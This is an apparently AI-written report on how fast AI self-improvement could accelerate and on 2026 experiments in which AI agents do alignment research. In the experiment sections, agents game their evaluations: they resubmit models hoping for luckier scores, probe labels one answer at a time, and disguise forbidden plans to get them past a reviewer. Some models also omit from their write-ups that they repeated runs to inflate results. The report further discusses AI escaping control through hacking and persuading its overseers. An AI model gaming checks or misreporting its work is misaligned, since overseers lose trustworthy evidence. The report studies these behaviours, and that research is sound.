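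Each doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before but is done by twice the workforce, so it takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long. Equivalently, research input R accumulates at a rate proportional to A, so dR/dt = kR^r, where k depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run. The proportional growth rate of R is then kR^(r−1), which rises as R grows if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

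Economists usually write the model as dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ, where E is the labour at work at a given moment, λ accounts for duplicated effort, β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β.

When r stays above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total, and A reaches infinity on a definite date. Real software has limits, which *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, Forethought, 2025) puts at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of the first fully automated researchers. That leaves room for 20 to 53 doublings, so the limits are probably too far away to slow growth before the window for correcting AI systems closes.

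### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet observed a fully automated AI company, so researchers estimate r from past progress. When software improves at a steady rate, r is roughly the growth rate of software capability divided by the growth rate of research input. If both triple every year, r is 1.

Eth and Davidson applied this to several kinds of software. Ege Erdil and colleagues had done it for computer chess in 2024. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. The newest figures are in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

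| Estimate by | Kind of software | Central r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | About 1 | Not given |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
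| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | Not given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The newer estimates are close to 1. That doesn't mean r has fallen, since the estimates measure somewhat different things.

Tadepalli looks at how quickly the computing power needed to run a model at a given level of performance falls, since that power determines how many AI researchers a company can employ. Earlier estimates mostly used the computing power needed to train a model. He pools four measurements, giving most weight to the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. He estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The corresponding logarithmic growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07.

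A serious weakness of the historical record is that laboratories were adding chips very quickly while they were adding staff. Greenblatt, in *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, estimates that a company's algorithms improve three- or fourfold a year, while its labour grows 1.6-fold after adjusting for duplicated effort and its hardware grows fourfold. If the hardware produced most of the improvement, r for labour alone is much lower than the ratio of algorithmic growth to labour growth. Tadepalli counts only staff as the input, so this doubt applies to his figure too.

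Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought large gains in big training runs but only small gains in little ones, so some of what looks like software progress may depend on chips that became available at the same time.

Other errors push the estimates down. Most estimates leave out gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers refine a model, and from tools that let models act as agents. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. If one brilliant researcher can do what many mediocre ones can't, the estimates understate how much capability gains add to research. Researchers are also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in a field, and Chan and colleagues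 note that the resulting error could go either way.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields and get an r of about 1.4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months. Their averages also give a λ of 1.4, meaning that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. Most economists assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. With λ at 1 and the same r, progress would become ten times faster in about 23 months, only half a year later.

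### An illustration with five doublings

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose that AI already does all the research, that AI capability, A, doubles five times between the lower and upper limits of the window, and that the first doubling takes three months. Five doublings multiply capability by 32, which is about three years of software progress if software improves threefold a year.

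| r | Each doubling takes | Length of the window | Research input used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 30 months | 140 |
| 1 | As long as the last | 15 months | 31 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | 12 months | 17 |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 8 months | 5 |

The last column gives the AI labour used for capability research during the window, as a multiple of all the research input before the window opened. It equals 32^(1/r) − 1.

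Yudkowsky was right that steady growth requires r to be almost exactly 1, but this matters less over five doublings. The window at r = 0.7 is less than four times as long as the one at r = 2, although progress eventually dies away in the first case and explodes in the second. For people trying to align AI within the window, the difference in the amount of research is much bigger, at almost thirtyfold.

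A takeoff can also be fast because the AI workforce is large. Suppose r is 1 and the company has twice as many chips for running AI researchers. Every doubling then takes six weeks, and the window closes after 7.5 months instead of 15. The AI systems still do 31 units of capability research before it closes, because five doublings take that much work at any speed. If alignment gets one hour of AI labour for every nine that capability research gets, it receives about 3.4 units of work in both cases.

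The larger workforce leaves less calendar time, so people have half as long to read and check the work. Researchers can also run fewer experiments that depend on one another's results. If each takes a month, they can run 15 in a row in the longer window and seven in the shorter one.

A high r reduces both the length of the window and the AI labour available for alignment. At r = 2 the window lasts about eight months, nearly the same as with the doubled workforce, but alignment gets only half a unit of AI labour instead of 3.4. Two equally fast takeoffs can therefore allow very different amounts of alignment research. If AI labour will be the scarce input, the main concern is a high r. If human checking will be scarce, a fast takeoff is a concern whatever its cause.

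The illustration makes the gap between values of r look somewhat larger than it is. The first doubling takes three months in every row only if the starting workforce is about four times as large at r = 0.7 as at r = 2. Measured in months of work by each row's starting workforce, the total labour differs about eightfold between those rows instead of thirtyfold.

The AI research workforce could well be very large. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. An AI uses about half a million tokens to do a day's worth of human research, so the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ. They say this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models.

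Davidson and Houlden's forecast depends on such a jump in labour. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, they give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years will. They count progress from chips as well as software, so three years comes to about eleven doublings. At their central r of 1.2, eleven doublings fit into a year only if the first takes less than two months. Their model therefore includes an initial speed-up when the company first deploys its automated researchers. On these assumptions, the takeoff is fast largely because the AI workforce is big, which is the better case for getting alignment work from AI but a bad one for having humans check it.

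### Scarce compute for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a company's stock of chips doesn't grow just because its software improves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat labour and compute as joint inputs to research. Their model depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. σ is high if AI researchers can get by with careful design and small experiments, and low if they have to test every important idea in a large run.

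| Value of σ | What extra labour does | What a lasting acceleration needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1 | Replaces compute | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Helps, with compute always counting for a fixed share | r above 1 divided by labour's share, so above 2 if the share is half |
| Below 1 | Runs into a ceiling set by compute | Each discovery must make the next easier |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible because, if discoveries made further discoveries easier to that extent, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

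They estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries over that time. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute and labor are good substitutes. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

A second version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, so experiments get more expensive as the models grow. Better algorithms don't help, because they stretch the compute for experiments and for the largest models equally. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. Negative values make no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

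So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu's staff numbers include people who do no research, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training.

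If σ is below 1, software progress can't accelerate forever, but it can still accelerate for a long time. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson considers a case that corresponds to a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs started with equal weight, the same formula would cap the speedup at two times.

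In the illustration, with r at 1, σ at 0.83 and equal starting weights, a workforce 32 times as large gets only about four times as much research done. If the first doubling still takes three months, the five doublings take about 39 months instead of 15. At r = 2 they take about 17 months instead of eight. Even a fairly mild compute shortage would therefore more than double the time available.

A shortage of compute would also leave more labour for alignment. In the 39-month case, AI systems do nearly five times as much work before the window closes, because most of the extra labour adds little to capability. Conceptual alignment research, which needs few chips for experiments, could use that labour if people can judge the results. Alignment experiments on the largest models would face the same shortage as capability experiments.

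### Training time

A company with a better algorithm still has to train a model with it. The largest runs can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much this would slow an automated company. But developers can improve an existing model through post-training instead of training a new one. More efficient training also shortens the run needed to reach a given level of capability.

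Training time would stop an acceleration only if every generation needed a long run and the gain from one generation to the next stopped growing. Otherwise, a bigger workforce finds more improvements during each run, and the next model includes all of them.

Suppose, in the illustration, that a new model arrives only every three months and the previous one does the research in between. At r = 1 nothing changes, because each run gives one doubling. At r = 2 the window lasts 12 months instead of about eight, but capability rises in jumps, to 2, 5, 19 and then 146 times the starting level. The upper limit is 32, so a single run takes the company from a model that people can still correct, at 19, to one far beyond the limit, at 146. Slow training gives people more time between models, but it also makes overshooting the limit easier.

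### Tasks that resist automation

The definition of r assumes that AI does all of the research. Until then, the tasks that humans still do limit how fast the research can go. But when AI automates 80% of a project, the speedup is capped at fivefold only if extra work on the automated tasks cannot make up at all for scarce work on the others.

Tadepalli allows some substitution between tasks, using an elasticity of 0.61 from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. With that value, a company whose AI does unlimited work on 80% of the tasks could produce about 60 times as much research as its human staff could alone.

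That is still a limit, and acceleration can continue only if AI keeps raising it by taking over more tasks. Under Tadepalli's condition, each doubling of cumulative research must automate at least 24% of the tasks that still need people. If it automates fewer, the remaining human work eventually slows progress, however good AI is at the other tasks.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses task length to estimate how much of the work AI can automate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to bigger training runs. From the lengths of 96 tasks that METR had timed, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60%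 of the remaining work.

The weak step in Tadepalli's calculation is using task length to measure difficulty. An experienced scientist might choose a research direction in an afternoon, and that choice could be much harder to automate than a month of coding. METR's tasks are mostly software and well-defined research work, so they may provide little evidence about this kind of judgement. If the tasks only humans can do are mainly short ones that need such judgement, AI will take them over more slowly than Tadepalli calculates.

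The second part of his condition is that AI must become more efficient to run, quickly enough to staff the tasks it takes over. The r of 1.07 measures this, and it only just passes. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both parts held in 49% of them. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the evidence. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. No simulation in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

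Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated research already sustains its own acceleration. They multiply three quantities: the software progress that a given increase in research effort brings, the increase in AI capability that better software brings, and the increase in research effort that more capable AI brings. A product above 1 means progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They put the first quantity at about 1 and the second at about 6.5, using an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores. For the product to reach 1, the third has to be at least 0.15, which means a one-point gain on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

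Nobody has a good measurement of the third quantity, the productivity gain per point. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point over the 16 points their models had gained since February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower. But they expect it to be rising, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did.

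Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, described the calibration as "very loose" in a summary published with METR (2026). They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be short-lived. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose that AI can improve only the parts that use half of the compute. Even if it cut their compute use to zero, the whole process would be at most twice as efficient, which is one doubling. For AI to achieve five doublings, the parts it cannot improve must use no more than about 3% of the compute at the start. This condition is hard to meet, which gives some reason to expect pauses within the window unless AI learns to improve the remaining parts too.

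### What the illustration leaves out

The illustration starts when AI does all the research, but the window probably opens earlier, because AI that does half of the research can already help with alignment. This earlier period makes the window longer, but it may add much less AI labour than an equally long period later on, because the AI workforce is still small and people still do the harder parts.

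New chips would shorten the window. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so it would more than quadruple in 15 months. Some of the new chips would run more AI researchers, which speeds up the takeoff without reducing the total labour. Others would go into bigger training runs, which raise capability without any research. These runs would cover part of the range between the two capability limits, so the AI would do less work before reaching the upper one.

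The upper limit in the illustration is fixed at 32 times the starting capability, which is only a guess. If better monitoring raised it to 64, the extra doubling would add three months at r = 1 and increase the research input from 31 units to 63. At r = 2, it would add only about two weeks and increase the input from about 5 units to 7. Alignment progress that raises the limit therefore adds much less time when r is high.

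Finally, A is a single number, but AI may improve unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. They expect an acceleration to come first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Much hacking is also easy to check, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails. An AI could therefore hack well enough to escape its developer's control while it is still bad at judging whether an alignment argument is sound.

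## Experiments on AI systems doing alignment research

In experiments in 2026, AI agents beat experienced researchers at alignment problems where a computer could score every attempt. The agents were AI models that could write code, train other models, read the results and decide what to try next, with little or no human help. They did much worse when they had to invent a new training method or answer an open research question.

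### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People will eventually have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so some of their feedback will be wrong. OpenAI's Superalignment team studied this problem by using a small model in place of the person to supervise a more capable one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents at Anthropic the same problem to research. Leike, who had led the OpenAI team, was a co-author.

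In this set-up, a small model labels a set of examples and gets many of them wrong. The researcher has to train a larger model on those labels to do as well as it would have with correct ones. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the "performance gap recovered". A score of 0 means the larger model did no better than the small one, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. If the small model is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the larger model to 80%, a method that brings it to 70% scores 0.5.

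The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. They worked separately but shared code and findings, and used 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The human work may have cost about as much, since two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, which comes to about $17,000 at $150 an hour.

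The score of 0.97 probably overstates the agents' performance, because they could submit answers to the test as often as they liked and keep the best result. Some tried many random starting points for the same method and built on whichever happened to score highest. Others worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. When Wen and colleagues tried the coding version of the task, agents ignored the teacher and ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

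Testing the methods on other kinds of data is a better check. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods developed on chatbot data on mathematics and coding data, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method worked on both. The second worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the larger model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect their way of drawing out the model's own judgements was too crude, so a better attempt might still succeed.

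Wen and colleagues concluded that the hard part of such research is shifting from coming up with and testing ideas to designing good tests, much as Cotton-Barratt expected. They also argue that a general solution to the problem the agents worked on would help with research that nobody can score, because people could then train a strong AI on their own imperfect judgements. The failure on Sonnet 4 suggests that the agents have not found one yet.

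### Ten alignment failures that benchmarks can measure

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes a later, broader test by two of the same researchers, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, and Chen Yueh-Han of the Anthropic Fellows Program. They picked ten faults that researchers already know how to measure. Models may agree with a user's mistakes (sycophancy), comply with a disguised harmful request (a jailbreak), or obey instructions hidden in a document they are reading. They may seek power, state things they privately represent as false, make claims a source does not support, or treat people differently by demographic group. They may also reveal private information, exploit a flawed measure of success, or hide their uncertainty.

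For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then looked for a fix in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and used the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result on a leaderboard. The agents could read and build on one another's results and code.

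Chen and colleagues did not let the agents copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on benchmark questions, and had another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code to enforce this. They also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, because a model can become safer just by becoming less useful.

The measure of success was the "safety headroom closed", which is the share of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method covers:

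headroom closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% closes half of its headroom. For each fault, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of headroom closed on three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the headroom on one benchmark and 20% on another, the geometric mean is 40%, while the ordinary average is 50%. If it closes none on even one benchmark, the score is zero, so an agent cannot score well by improving one benchmark and ignoring the others.

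Scores rose for all ten faults, though much of each fault could remain. In side experiments on sycophancy, for instance, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the headroom. In one of them, removing the literature survey cut the figure from 29% to 21%, while removing internet access made no visible difference. Each condition had only one run, so these differences are suggestive at best.

Chen and colleagues also tested methods for each fault on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark in all ten cases. Selected methods also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI puts another through difficult conversations and grades its behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every fault. The audit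 is the cleaner test, because the researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to the unseen benchmark. They needed several independent ways of measuring the same fault, which people had to build and check beforehand. For sycophancy and jailbreaks, these measures already existed from years of published work.

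### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked people to propose remedies. The 28 participants had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They supplied ideas for seven of them, and the conditions differed a good deal from those of the agents:

| | Human researchers | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
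| Attempts | 30 ideas across seven faults | Roughly 150 scored methods for each fault |
| Time | Up to eight hours for an idea | Up to 48 hours for five agents |
| Feedback | None before the final score | A score after every attempt |
| Cost of labour | $150 an hour | About $4 an hour for each agent |

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the faults, every human idea either damaged the model's general abilities or failed to improve at least one of the benchmarks.

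This does not show that the agents are better researchers. A person who could see that an idea had failed on one benchmark would probably fix it, but the participants never had the chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents' score is also inflated because it is the best of about 150. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by two points, the best would look about five points better than it was. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

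The result does show that a company can search cheaply through many plausible remedies. At the rates in the table, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, while four people working for eight hours each cost $4,800. Neither figure includes the cost of the computing power used to train the models.

Most of the agents' remedies were close to published ones. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach from 2023. For power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one answer over another, mostly with a standard technique. The human ideas were no more novel according to an AI judge, which scored them 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the winning agent methods. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that the judge considered novel, the agents' benchmark scores stayed the same or rose.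 In the audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

In 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. In the earlier study, by contrast, Wen and colleagues found that agents improved faster and got further when each received a distinct, loosely worded direction. Agents without directions concentrated on a few approaches. The later agents ran on a newer model and began by surveying the literature, and either difference might have made human directions less useful. They also worked on problems with known remedies, where choosing a good direction matters less.

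Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, an agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. The true rate may be higher, because the count includes only cases that an AI monitor flagged and another copy of Claude confirmed. Chen and colleagues also point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

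### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

In those experiments Claude Opus 4.8 trained much weaker models, but the plan needs AI systems to align stronger ones. In an early attempt at this, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training in good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the unfinished Opus 4.8 scores 158.

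Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten faults together, and Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made one of them much worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, while published recipes for other models use hundreds of thousands or more.

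This is the most direct experimental support for the plan so far, and it is encouraging that a slightly weaker model got so close with so little data. But Anthropic's full training covers many things beyond these ten faults. Sonnet 5 also worked against the same audit that produced the final score, so the experiment lacks the independent check that the small-model experiments had. And the gap between teacher and pupil was only two points, which fits a plan in which each generation is a modest advance on the last but gives little evidence about what happens if one training run produces a much larger jump.

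A high audit score is also weaker evidence of alignment when the model is more capable. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested. This prevents training from increasing that awareness, but it does not show how a model that is already aware would behave outside tests.

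Some faults may have no test, perhaps because they are new in the most capable models or were too rare in weaker ones for anyone to have built a benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to predict the next model's faults from those of earlier models, though nobody knows how well that would work for faults that appear suddenly.

Other faults may take a long time to appear. Five agents can complete 150 half-hour training runs in about 15 hours. If a fault appeared only after a model had worked on its own for two days, testing 150 remedies on the same equipment would take 60 days. A company could run more tests at once, but then each test could draw less on the results of the others. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not test whether their remedies still work after long periods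 of further training on other tasks, which a frontier model would normally receive.

### Inventing a new training method

Epoch AI ran a harder test of invention in October 2026. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could match a recent human discovery without having seen it: SDPO, a training method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Developers who train a model by reward usually tell it only whether each attempt succeeded. SDPO also uses text that explains a failure, such as the error message from a crashed program, and the model learns from its own mistakes without a stronger model to teach it.

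Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, with no internet access, and asked them to invent a training method that would beat SDPO, a strong existing one. On a generous estimate, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. The improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

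Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept those that happened to score best, and their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented the methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye had to check everything by hand, which uses up some of the time automation is supposed to save.

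Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one.

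Epoch's agents had a score to improve, just as Chen's did, so having a benchmark was not enough. Chen's agents began with untrained small models and a large literature on how to repair them, and any clear improvement counted. But Epoch's agents began from a strong method and had to find an advance comparable to a good new paper. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found a similar limit when it had recent models try to raise a score without internet access. It reported that the models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

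This suggests that AI agents can already tune and combine known remedies for misalignment. If aligning a more capable AI requires a new kind of remedy, agents as capable as those in Epoch's test would probably not find it, even if they could measure success well. One test on one discovery can't show how far off that ability is. Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

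### Open research questions

In open-ended research, people also have to decide what to measure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the main question of a good paper that was not yet public. The people who had written the paper then graded the agent's version as they would a submission to a leading conference. The agent could not have learned the answer from the internet, and its graders had spent months on the question.

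Kirgis and colleagues did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. One was about the personas a language model can adopt and how well people can control them, a question close to alignment. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, GPUs and full web access.

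Reviewers clearly rejected both papers. David Africa, who forecasts that judgement will be the last part of alignment research to be automated, gave the one on personas 2 out of 6 and called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen gave the other paper 1 out of 6. Its agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could, which Nguyen called "highly non-scientific". Before the experiment, the median estimate among 12 collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

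Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial data and abandoned them too soon. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other had six ideas and discarded them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. Neither started again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

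Better criticism alone would not have rescued the papers. The agents could send drafts to their own AI reviewers, who never accepted one in about 15 rounds of review. These reviewers found many of the problems that Africa and Nguyen later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They seemed unable to tell a fatal objection from a minor one when both appeared in the same list.

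The agents did much better at engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Agents could save a lot of time for people who already know which experiment they want, but not if they spend six days on the wrong one.

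Unlike the agents in the other tests, these did not exaggerate. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, and the agents dropped their more exciting claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents invented or misreported a result five times, and the main agent caught it each time. One possible reason for the agents' restraint is that they had no numerical benchmark score to raise. With so few experiments, it is hard to be sure.

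Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected their choices. However, the agents had generous resources, and GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when it attempted the second question. It found a more realistic dataset, but spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for writing the paper.

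Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. This limit may also partly explain its poor results in Epoch's experiment, so the strongest systems inside companies could be better at this work than the public tests suggest.

Newer public models have not clearly closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. At the end of November 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* described AI systems as proposing and testing their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

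Failing at open-ended research would slow capability research as well as alignment research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research, as opposed to improving measurable scores. If very little of it does, these failures would slow alignment research more.

### Whether experts would notice bad alignment research

Graders in Epoch's test and in the shadow evaluations could compare the AI's work with a good human answer. Owen and Bye had the SDPO paper, and Africa and Nguyen had their own research. People who review an AI's work on an unsolved alignment problem will have no such answer. The two tests showed that the work was poor, but they did not measure how often reviewers without an answer would have noticed. That rate is what matters for the hidden errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

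A persuasive AI could make the reviewer's job even harder. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, note that researchers have not yet systematically studied how AI could sway the people who oversee it, and the eight specialists they surveyed disagreed about where the risk was greatest. Experiments on misplaced trust in AI, such as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), recruit members of the public, who may respond to an AI's arguments differently from an alignment researcher reading a paper in their own field. Early tests suggest that people are poor at detecting deliberately bad AI research, even with AI help.

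AI reviewers might fill some of the gap, but the shadow evaluations leave their value uncertain. The agents' own reviewers rejected every draft, but because every draft was bad, this does not show that they can tell good research from bad. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents cited this opinion in their final reports. Testing whether AI reviewers can recognise good research would require giving them strong papers as well as weak ones, and the agents in these experiments had not produced any strong papers.

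## Measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research

AI agents that fail at open-ended research on their own can still save a lot of time for the people who direct them. The more time they save, the sooner AI will become too capable to correct. Companies rarely let outsiders see data on these time savings. The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal records for eleven weeks in 2026.

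### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores, including the scores of unreleased models. It did not ask to try those models.

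In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the model succeeded. METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. If AECI rose ten points a year before October 2025, it has risen by about 19 a year since. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists how the estimate varies with the method:

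| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
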